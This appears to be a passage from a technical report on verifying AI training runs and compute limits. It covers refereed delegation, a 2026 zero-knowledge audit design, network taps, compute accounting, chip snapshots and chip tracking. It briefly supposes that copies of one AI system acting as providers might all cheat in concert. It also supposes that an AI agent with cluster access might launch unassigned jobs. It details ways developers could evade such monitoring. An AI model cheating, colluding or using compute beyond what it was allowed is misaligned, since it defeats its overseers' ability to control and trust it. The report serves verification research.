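Verde uses fewer rounds because hashes are short enough for each provider to send about 100 at once. In a run of a million steps, the first batch narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps, the second to 100, and the third to one. During training, the providers save 100 checkpoints, which fill a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. They then re-run the disputed stretches, which adds about 1% to their work. Hashing the weights of such a model after every step would take about 15 seconds each time, or 174 days for a million steps on one machine.

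A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee. Each provider therefore lists the operations in the disputed step, such as matrix products, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of this list already served as the hash of the checkpoint, so neither provider can change the list now. The referee goes to the first entry where the lists differ:

- If the operations differ, the referee compares them with the agreed model.
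- If the inputs differ, it checks which one matches the agreed checkpoint or the output of an earlier, undisputed operation.
- If only the outputs differ, it recalculates that one operation.

The last case takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix product into smaller pieces and continue the search.

Random checks would almost certainly miss a single false step in a million, but if the second provider is honest, the disagreement between A and B leads the referee straight to it.

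Honest providers must again agree to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions in every sum. A GPU can still calculate the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but every GPU adds the terms of each entry in the same order, so providers need no rounding log. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. RepOps so far supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, and even an 80-gigabyte GPU did not have enough memory for full training of the 8-billion-parameter model.

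### If no provider is honest

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. Being more intelligent does not help a dishonest provider in the dispute itself, because the referee only compares hashes and recalculates one operation. To win, the dishonest provider would have to break the hash function, or corrupt the referee or the honest provider.

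If all the providers are dishonest and return the same false weights, no dispute arises and the client accepts those weights. If they return different false weights, the referee rejects all but one set, which the client accepts.

Adding providers helps only if they fail independently. If three providers each have an independent 10% probability of cheating, all three cheat in one case out of a thousand. If they are copies of one AI system, the probability that all three cheat may stay close to 10%, and even a hundred copies would then protect the client hardly more than one. Copies that receive the same job and reason in the same way may all decide to cheat. They could also produce the same false weights without communicating, for instance by making the same change to the data.

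Arun and colleagues write that providers should be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by sharing a data centre. By the same reasoning, a client should avoid providers that rely on the same AI system to run their jobs. Shared software is also a risk, because an error in a common library would give every provider the same wrong answer.

Providers can also return the same wrong hash if B sees A's before answering, because B can copy it and skip the work. To prevent this, each provider should first send a hiding commitment to its result, bound to its own identity, and open it only after the others have sent their commitments. The client can also repeat some random steps itself. This would expose colluding providers that skipped most of the training, but it would probably miss a single false step.

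### Cost compared with a cryptographic proof

The table adds up the work of everyone involved, as a multiple of ordinary training. The figures come from different models and machines.

| Method | Total computation | What the client relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test of Choi and colleagues | 1.01, plus any retraining | statistical tests that a new attack might evade |
| Trainer and one auditor (Srivastava and colleagues) | 2.5–3.1 | an honest auditor |
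| Two providers with Verde, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 3.3 | one honest provider |
| Cryptographic proof (Kaizen), VGG-11 | more than 150 | cryptographic assumptions |

The last figure compares Kaizen's 15 minutes per step with the 6 seconds that Srivastava and colleagues needed to train and audit a step of the same kind of network. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues put the computation needed for proofs at no less than 10,000 times that of the original task. Newer systems need less than 100 times for inference, but proofs of training have not reached that level. Liang and colleagues still call it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model.

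A proof's advantages justify some of the extra computation. It needs no honest second party, so collusion is not a concern, and it keeps the data and weights secret. Kaizen's proof also stays the same size however long the run is, while the rounding log for VGG-11 grows by 1.2 megabytes per step and would reach 1.2 terabytes after a million steps.

### What is in use

Gensyn has since applied reproducible arithmetic to inference, where repeating a run takes little compute. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which runs more than 40 open models. Each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. Anyone who doubts the output can run the job again on their own supported hardware and compare the results. The receipt does not show whether the prompt was truthful or whether the model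 is good.

Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which AI models grade other models' answers and Verde settles disputes between providers. On 22 April 2026, Gensyn (2026) launched Delphi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of events and AI models decide who was right. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, every decision comes with a receipt that can be used to repeat it. These decisions take little enough computation that many people can repeat them, unlike a large training run.

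### Who could repeat a frontier run

Few organisations have enough hardware to act as a second provider for the largest models. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. It could instead repeat just a few runs, but developers must not know in advance which ones.

The other candidates are rival developers. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a client using two competing services to audit each other. Competition makes collusion less likely, but a rival needs the data and the recipe to repeat a run, and ends up with the weights. The parties could use an isolated cluster that they both trust, as Choi and colleagues suggest for their own tests, but a full repetition would need a cluster about as large as the original.

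Choi and colleagues also propose a method that requires less hardware from the verifier. The verifier picks a segment, and the developer repeats it on its own machines, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks a shorter segment within it, and the process continues until a segment is short enough for the verifier to repeat itself. The procedure resembles Verde's search, but there is no second provider whose results could be compared with the developer's. The verifier therefore has to choose each segment at random or on suspicion, and can easily miss a single false step.

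## A 2026 design for verifying frontier pre-training

Regulators can rarely repeat a frontier training run, so they rely on what developers report. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than about 10^25 operations, and each developer reports its own total. A cryptographic proof could replace that report, but in earlier studies researchers considered such proofs impractical for runs of this size. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued otherwise in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

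They answer two judgements in particular. Yonadav Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs on very large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimated in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proofs need about 500,000 times the computation of the original task, and objected that existing systems reveal the model's architecture.

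The figure of 500,000 is a rough estimate for inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training. Baker and colleagues counted zkLLM's 803-second proof of one pass as the proof of a single token. Without a proof, the same type of GPU running the same model processes 668 tokens a second, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds. If the pass covers 2,048 tokens, as *Towards Secure and Private AI* reports, the ratio falls to about 260. Neither ratio measures the overhead of proving a whole training run.

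The new design proves only a small random sample of the run, which avoids the computation needed to prove all of it. It covers *dense pre-training*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The cost estimates are based on a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and a training budget of $100 million. The developer is still the prover, but an auditor replaces the client as verifier.

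### Commitments before and during training

Before training, the developer publishes a single hash of the recipe, the data and the starting weights:

> h = H( H(R) ‖ root(D) ‖ root(W0) )

Here ‖ means concatenation and root means the Merkle root. The recipe R lists every operation in a training step, the number format, the order of additions, the seed s and the rule for choosing batches. The auditor sees only the hash of R. The program that checks the proofs is public and works for any model, so the architecture stays secret. But the auditor knows only that the developer followed some fixed recipe, so anything a regulator cares about needs a separate proof.

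The auditor next picks random examples from D by their position. The developer runs one training step on them, starting from W0, and proves the result. This shows that the committed recipe works on the committed data, but not where W0 came from. A developer could therefore start from weights it had already trained and leave that earlier compute out of its total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of W0's origin as a later upgrade.

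The developer must also be able to repeat any step to the last bit. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, this requirement slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The slowdown is far larger with RepOps, which has to produce identical results on different types of GPU, whereas here the developer repeats its steps on the same type.

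In these tests, the GPUs divided the weights among themselves but did not split individual matrix products. Large runs often do both. When GPUs in one machine split a product, they must add up their partial results. For large messages, the only deterministic settings tested cut the data rate by 64% or 89%. The researchers expect custom software can avoid most of this loss.

During training, the GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer: its input, its output and four intermediate results of attention. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain where each link includes a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot change an early step without changing all the later links. For 126 layers and a text of 2,048 tokens, the GPUs hash about 35 gigabytes per step.

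Existing code for this hashing slowed training by 1.6–3.3%, and the researchers project 0.5–1.5% for an optimised version. The projection assumes a GPU can hash 80 to 120 gigabytes a second. The proposed hash function, Poseidon, reaches less than one gigabyte a second on commercial network processors, so someone needs to test the projection with Poseidon on GPUs. The projection also covers only the six sets of values, but the chain requires a root for the new weights after every step, which adds 810 gigabytes of hashing across the cluster.

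### Why the auditor records network traffic

Because the developer produces all these commitments, it could compute a small, correct run on a few machines, publish the matching roots as the record of the whole cluster, and use the other machines for something else. Every proof would pass, because the published run is internally consistent. A client who only wants the right WT might not mind, but a regulator wants to know what the whole cluster did.

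The auditor therefore attaches its own *network tap* to the cables between the machines. The tap copies the passing data without changing it and hashes the copy into a second Merkle tree. Because training is deterministic, the committed run can produce only one sequence of messages, and the tap's record has to match it.

Suppose the small network from the earlier example of a gradient step is split across two machines, with the first weight matrix U on machine 1 and the output weights v on machine 2. Machine 1 turns the input (1, 2) into the hidden values (3, 0) and sends them to machine 2. Machine 2 calculates the output 6 and the error 1, then sends back the gradient (2, 1). The tap records both messages.

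If the auditor asks about the first hidden value, the developer opens the input (1, 2), the first column of U, which is (1, 1), and the result 3. The proof shows three things:

- 1·1 + 2·1 = 3, and ReLU leaves 3 unchanged.
- The input, the weights and the result match the developer's commitments.
- The number 3 appears at the right place in the message that the tap recorded.

If machine 1 had actually used the weights (2, 1), it would have sent 4. A commitment to 3 would then not match what the tap recorded, while a commitment to 4 would match the tap but not the developer's own weights.

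The tap has to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, so it uses SHA-256, which is fast in ordinary hardware. But proving a SHA-256 operation takes about 100 times as much computation as proving a Poseidon operation. The developer therefore uses Poseidon for its own commitments, which the proofs open far more often than the tap's.

Until suitable taps exist, the design allows programmable network cards that sign a record of the traffic. The auditor then has to trust the card's manufacturer and software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the cards weaker than physical taps and want taps wherever the developer has large resources for cheating.

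### Choosing steps after the record is frozen

The developer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check. Before training starts, the auditor picks a secret audit seed, separate from the training seed s, and publishes a commitment to it. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record. Only then does the auditor reveal the audit seed. A public function turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual values to check.

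To answer an audit, the developer needs the weights from each chosen step. One copy of 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large cluster. Keeping a copy for every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The developer can instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps in between. The parties can also divide the run into windows, each with its own audit seed, and let the developer delete a window's data after answering its audit. The 81 terabytes cover only the weights, and proving a weight update also requires the optimiser's internal state.

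### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

For each chosen step, the developer repeats the computation on its GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM as unproven claims. The zkVM runs the public checking program, not the training step. The program compares sampled values with the published roots and recalculates only those values.

The proof covers the numbers that the GPU actually used, rather than an integer version of the model. These numbers are in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, with sums in 32-bit floating point. Freivalds' check doesn't work on them because A(Bx) and Cx are rounded at different points and can differ even when C is correct.

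The proof therefore recalculates single entries of C, adding the terms in the same order as the GPU. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as integers, and enforces the rounding rules with equations. Each multiply-add takes about 90 equations. The proof can use a lookup table for an activation function.

Checking every entry of a single large matrix product would take about 5 × 10^13 equations. If the auditor instead sampled 4,605 entries from each product, the probability of missing a falsification of 1% of a product's entries would be about 10^−20. With sampling, checking a full training step, including all layers and the forward and backward passes, would take about 2.6 × 10^13 equations.

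If a GPU can prove a million equations a second, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove such a step, at a cost of about $14,000. A single operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. The proofs can be merged into one of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds. The researchers suggest an audit of 10,000 single operations, 500 passes through one layer, 100 passes through six layers and 10 full steps. This would cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget.

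### Measured and projected figures

Only the slowdown from deterministic training rests on a measurement of the whole training process, and that measurement used a much smaller model.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | measured with 7 billion parameters, then applied to 405 billion |
| Hashing | 0.5–1.5% | projected; existing code added 1.6–3.3% |
| Weights for 100 steps | 81 TB, under 0.1% | calculated from the size of the weights |
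| Audit proofs | 0.33% | projected from assumed proving speeds |
| Total overhead | about 2–10% | sum of the above |
| Deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | the researchers' forecast |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic and that each multiplication could take from 50 to 150 equations. The size of a training step is a larger uncertainty. The calculation covers 2,048 tokens, so 100,000 steps of that size would process about 205 million tokens, far fewer than the 8.8 billion on which Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2. A real step combines many portions of this size, and proving all of them would cost much more than $14,000.

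Most of the 2–10% overhead comes from making the run reproducible and recording it. The auditor then asks for proofs of only a tiny part. The researchers describe their overhead as five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate of 500,000, but that estimate was for proving an entire computation. At $14,000 each, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

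### Enforcing a limit on compute

A developer can add a compute limit to its first commitment. Each step proof then includes a running total of compute, which must stay below the limit. To exceed the limit on the same cluster without declaring it, the developer would have to use a larger model, more training steps or more data than it committed to.

A wider model has weight matrices of a different shape, so opening a single weight can expose it. Additional layers or steps cause additional traffic, which the auditor can detect by comparing the number of messages with the declared run. Undeclared data takes a few random checks. If the developer trains on α times the declared amount, one check of a training input misses the undeclared part with probability 1/α, so Q checks all miss it with probability

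> α^(−Q)

Seven checks would therefore detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, while detecting a 10% addition with the same probability would take 49. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Checking rules about the data's content requires denser sampling, because a few forbidden texts don't change the shape of the weights or the amount of traffic.

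### A run with only a few altered steps

Suppose the developer follows R for all but one of 100,000 steps, and in that step each machine loads weights that the developer trained elsewhere. The machines still exchange the usual number of messages, so the auditor would have to check that step to notice the change.

An auditor who samples 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of catching the false one, and the ten full steps in the suggested audit give a 0.01% chance. The 10,000 checks of single operations help only if one of them falls on the false weight update. An auditor could check weight updates more often, since they take far less work to prove than matrix products. The developer could respond by falsifying the gradient as well, or by spreading the change over several steps.

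If instead 1% of the steps are false, 1,000 random checks have only about a 0.004% chance of missing them all, provided each check exposes any false step it lands on. If all 1,000 checks pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 of the 100,000 steps are false, but the claim R(D, W0, s) = WT requires every step to be correct.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade" for this reason. They suggest a later version that proves every step and combines the proofs recursively, as Kaizen does for much smaller models. Detection would then no longer depend on which steps the auditor picks, but the auditor would still be sampling values within each step.

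Honest runs can also contain false steps. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting an error, and the researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. A sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include between one and ten of them on average. When the developer repeats such a step on a healthy GPU, the result will not match the published roots, and under the rules the developer fails the audit. If the auditor makes exceptions for hardware faults, a dishonest developer can disguise its changes as faults. Distinguishing hardware faults from deliberate changes is one of the design's 13 open problems.

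### What still has to be built

When the paper appeared, nobody had proved a backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Liao and colleagues had proved training steps only for LoRA fine-tuning and in integer arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes LoRA fine-tuning as the natural starting point for proofs of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a Transformer with at least a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the model in their estimates. If the attempt fails for a fundamental reason, they would have to redesign the protocol.

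Comparing the traffic record with the commitments requires knowing which bytes of a message hold which number, and this problem is unsolved. Nvidia's communication software, NCCL, has no stable public format for its messages and often sends partial sums. Possible solutions include a modified NCCL, an additional program that writes each message in a standard format, and a special mode supported by Nvidia. Baker and colleagues also list the analysis of tap data among the main research problems.

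The tap cannot record traffic that stays inside a machine. For example, if eight GPUs in one machine split a matrix product, no independent device records the data they exchange. The researchers suggest that the GPUs could hash this traffic themselves in a protected mode, but current GPUs lack the necessary speed and interface.

The security analysis also assumes that nobody breaks into the tap and that the tap doesn't collude with the developer. In the formal version, the tap uses a secret key that must be kept from the auditor, because an auditor who had it could test guesses about the traffic. The developer and the auditor therefore both have to trust the tap.

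Several common ways of training fall outside the design:

- *Mixture-of-experts models* send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 work this way. The developer would have to commit to the choice of experts for every token, and the proof would have to show that the model chose them correctly.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own answers, so D does not exist beforehand. The proof would also have to cover how the model generated the answers and how the developer scored them. The researchers suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics and programming.
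- *Training across several data centres* uses connections that different organisations control. The auditor would have to combine records from several taps with different clocks and delays.

These exclusions matter because developers increasingly rely on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning to improve current models. Pre-training is a reasonable place to start because every later stage builds on its weights, but a limit that covers only pre-training would miss compute used afterwards.

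The 36-month forecast depends on progress on several of these problems at once. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a proposal by one of the paper's co-authors to fund follow-up theoretical work, is more cautious. The most likely failure, according to the proposal, is that secure protocols turn out to be too expensive and affordable ones turn out to be open to attack. The project would then map the trade-off between cost and security, and might prove that some goals are impossible.

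### Attested hardware and repeated runs

A certificate can also come from the chip itself. In *attestation*, a processor uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running, and the auditor checks the signature. This avoids the computation needed to prove the arithmetic, but anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. The auditor must therefore trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical protection. According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Baker and colleagues see on-chip security as the most transparent option, but warn that developers may have to replace insecure chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips made for verification would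 take six to ten years, and object that rival states would have to trust the same few manufacturers.

Another proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps the network taps but replaces most of the cryptography with repetition. Its main plan is to rerun randomly chosen parts of the recorded work on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature and become the better choice. The isolated computers would handle the developer's secrets, so both sides have to be satisfied that nothing leaks out. Like the zero-knowledge design, this proposal can only cover machines the auditor knows about. A forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, leaves unknown data centres out of scope.

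## Computation that was never declared

A certificate for one training run does not show what else the developer trained. The network taps in the 2026 design help detect other training, but only on machines that the auditor knows about, and stronger cryptography cannot reveal training on the rest.

### Two developers with the same proof

Suppose a regulator allows two developers, A and B, to carry out only the agreed training run. Both run R on D, deliver WT and submit a valid proof. A then stops, but B secretly trains a second model on additional machines in another building.

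B did everything that A did, so it can send the regulator exactly the same messages and answer any follow-up question in the same way. Whatever test the regulator applies to those messages,

> Pr[A passes] = Pr[B passes]

If honest developers pass 99% of the time, developers like B also pass 99% of the time. This would hold even if the regulator asked more questions, had unlimited computing power, required B to reveal D and all the weights, or had an auditor repeat the whole run, because B has nothing to hide about the run it declared.

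B has not broken the soundness of the proof, since the statement it proved is true. The proof covers only the values that a developer committed to, which are the same for A and B, so it cannot show that nothing else ran. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) encourages companies to publish hashed records of their large training runs, but notes that this would not prove they hadn't trained other models as well.

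The argument assumes that B has spare machines, or spare time on the declared ones, and that no trace of the second model reaches the regulator. A regulator can therefore try to count the machines, or gather evidence that B does not control, for example from power meters, inspections and employees.

The developer may not be the one running the undeclared work. An AI agent with access to a cluster could start jobs that nobody assigned to it, and the developer would then sign a false declaration in good faith.

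### What an account of all computation needs

Baker and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for checking that declared jobs explain nearly all the computation on a set of chips. The calculation needs the number of chips N, the peak rate r of each chip, the length of the period t, and the highest *utilisation* u that the chips could have reached. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into the job's own arithmetic. If the declared jobs needed at least w1, w2 and so on, then

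> undeclared operations ≤ N·r·t·u − (w1 + w2 + ...)

The work counted for each declared job has to be the least that the job could take because, as with inference proofs, a correct result doesn't show how much work was done. A developer that found a shortcut could declare the full amount and use the difference for something else. For example, the schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications, but Strassen's method needs only seven. A developer that declares eight and performs seven frees an eighth of its declared multiplications for other work, though it has to do some extra additions. If R fixes the order of every floating-point operation, this shortcut would change the rounding, and repeating the step would expose it.

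Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100s, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a developer declares a run of this size and reports a utilisation of 40%. The run would then take 67 days. If the chips really reach 45%, the developer finishes in just under 60 days and has the whole cluster to itself for another seven and a half. In that time it can perform

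> 3.8 × 10^25 × (45/40 − 1) = 4.75 × 10^24 operations

Every proof about the declared run would still be valid. The undeclared computation would be less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but about 15 times the training compute of GPT-3 and nearly twice that of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022.

The formula covers only the chips that the regulator counts. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish undeclared use of known clusters from clusters that nobody declared. A violator will choose whichever is easier to hide, so the regulator's chance of catching the violator is roughly that of the weaker check. The violator can also split the work between known and hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check.

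### Measuring spare capacity

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much computation known chips performed, using sensors outside the chips.

The simplest method is to count the hours the chips were active, then subtract the time the declared jobs would take at the best achievable utilisation. In the example, an inspector who assumes 45% utilisation finds seven and a half unexplained days. But the inspector would find the same gap if the developer were honest and its chips had reached only 40%. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware, and well-run training commonly reaches about 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a realistic optimum for each kind of job and cluster, and helping honest developers reach it, possibly for payment.

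An inspector could also measure the energy the chips use and estimate the number of operations from it. The estimate depends on the type of job, the cooling and the wear on the chips. Meta's throughput during the training of Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In the example, a 1% error would hide 3.8 × 10^23 operations, more than it took to train GPT-3.

Recomputation makes the energy figures harder to interpret. A training step takes about as much work as three forward passes, but many programs discard intermediate values and calculate them again during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole network raises the total to about four. A developer that declares this extra pass but stores the values instead can use a quarter of the measured operations for other work. The inspector could forbid or limit recomputation, but this would make training less efficient.

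The remaining option is to compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. The inspector could get the expected pattern by running the job on a small trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern the same, but they do not know how practical this attack is.

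A developer can give a false account of its computation even when the measurements are accurate, if it chooses how to interpret them. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. Based on energy use, the first server could have performed 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y, and the second could have performed 200 of X or 100 of Y. The developer declares 100 of X on the first and 100 of Y on the second, but it actually ran 200 of Y on the first and 200 of X on the second, so half the work is undeclared. The inspector can prevent this by accepting only declarations that assign jobs to servers efficiently.

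These methods all have margins of error, so Baker and colleagues consider them suitable mainly where it is acceptable for a small fraction of computation to go undeclared. They define large-scale use as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and do not promise to detect anything smaller.

### Keeping a chip occupied

If a developer declares some chips idle, a verifier could make the developer prove that the chips' memory is full. The verifier would fill each chip's memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, leaving no room for a model's weights. At an unpredictable moment, it would send a new random number and ask for a hash of that number combined with the entire contents of the memory.

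The answer has to arrive quickly, because the developer could otherwise move the random data to another machine and fetch it back when the question comes. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, can hash 100 gigabytes a second and can receive 50 gigabytes a second from outside. A chip that still held all the random data would answer in 0.8 seconds. A chip that had moved all of it away would need 1.6 seconds and miss a deadline of 0.8 seconds. But a chip that had moved only half could fetch the other 40 gigabytes back in 0.8 seconds while hashing the rest, so the test would guarantee only that half the memory was full. Faster hashing or a slower outside connection would raise that share.

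The chip can do other work after each answer, so the verifier would have to repeat the test often. The test also does not suit chips running a declared job, because the job needs the memory. For those chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a secure processor beside each chip that compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job.

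The verifier could also give idle chips puzzles whose answers are evidence of work. Cryptocurrency mining uses such a puzzle, the same search for a hash with leading zeros as in grinding, and anyone can check an answer by computing a single hash. But the puzzles would waste electricity, and the developer could solve them on cheaper, specialised chips elsewhere. Neither test covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

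### Recording what chips held in memory

Shavit proposes recording which models the chips worked on instead of measuring how heavily the chips were used. At random times, each chip's *firmware* (its built-in software) would save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory and keep a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to supply the record of a training run that produced those weights.

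A run of H operations that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day. If the developer owns C chips and each saves f snapshots a day on average, then a chip picked at random is incriminating with probability at least

> q = (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

Here Tm is the number of days between rounds of inspection, and the second factor is the probability that a chip saved a snapshot in that time. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to check

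> s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] · (Tm/T)

chips in each round. The factor Tm/T reduces the number for long runs, because inspectors get several chances to find them.

The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, with one snapshot per chip every ten days and chips as fast as an H100. The last two models are projections.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
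|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Several owners could each lend a few chips to a forbidden run, so that an audit of any one of them would probably find nothing. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which is the case in the last column. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that detecting a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person per year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

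Snapshots would also work well for detecting hidden use of the spare capacity in the example. If the developer used all 16,384 chips for a hidden model for the last seven and a half days, each chip would have a 53% chance of saving part of that model, and inspecting four chips would find it about 95% of the time. If the developer instead set aside a ninth of the chips for the whole 67 days, inspectors would need to check 20 chips for a 90% chance of finding the model. A power meter with a small error could miss either scheme.

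But this assumes that the firmware recorded the hidden weights and that the developer cannot forge a convincing training record for them. Proof-of-learning was vulnerable to such forgeries, and Shavit leaves the stronger version he needs as an open problem. A determined owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protection too, so inspectors would also look for signs of tampering.

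The firmware also cannot easily distinguish a training run from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor, and a dishonest owner could run undeclared training on the exempt ones.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors need a list of chips to choose from at random, so Shavit proposes an international directory that records the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the sizes used for efficient AI training. Governments could monitor their production lines and make the last registered holder responsible for any chip that goes missing. An inspector would ask the owner to show chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. As with spot checks on training steps, 300 requests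 would usually reveal that the owner had moved 1% of its chips elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and a hidden one is hard to distinguish from other computer facilities. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but would be less reliable than tracking. Inspectors could begin by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave between visits. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive computing facilities.

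A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places, which would time its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Delaying a reply can only make the chip seem farther away. But if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, another computer near the server can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against governments, and in 2024 they expected better ones to take at least two years.

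Chips sold before tracking begins are the hardest to count. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. If investigators failed to find 1% of them, about 40,000 would be missing. That is more than twice the number of H100s used to train Llama 3.1, although many of the missing chips would be less powerful. Scher and Thiergart hope to find most existing chips through owners' reports, whistleblowers and intelligence work, but acknowledge that these methods are less reliable than monitoring new chips.

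### Small sites that work together

A developer could spread its hidden chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would push violators towards *distributed training*, in which several sites train one model over long-distance connections. Sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

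One countermeasure is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text requires little bandwidth. Training across groups is harder because they have to exchange gradients. For a model with 405 billion weights, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 810 gigabytes and would take almost two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If every training step required such an exchange, a million steps would take over 200 years.

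The limit restricts what a chip can do and reveals nothing about the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes to support it. A developer could weaken the limit by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often, and progress in distributed training will probably make this easier. Inspectors would need physical access to every group to check that nobody had added a faster cable, so the limit does nothing about sites they have not found.

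Consumer graphics cards are another source of uncounted computing power. They have much slower connections than data-centre chips, which makes large training runs on them costly, though perhaps not impossible. Shavit leaves them out partly because monitoring them would mean policing people's personal computers. He suggests that regulators could look for the buildings that house large clusters of these cards, or track the fast network switches that connect them.

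### Chips that refuse undeclared work

Another approach is to make hidden chips useless. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes *flexHEGs*, AI chips with an added security processor. The processor can certify what the AI chip has done or block work that breaks agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor, and disables the device if someone tampers with it.

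Such a chip could require an expiring licence. In a version Baker and colleagues describe, the chip slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that its recorded work complies with the rules. A secret data centre could not obtain this confirmation without revealing its work, so its chips would soon lose most of their value. Because whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

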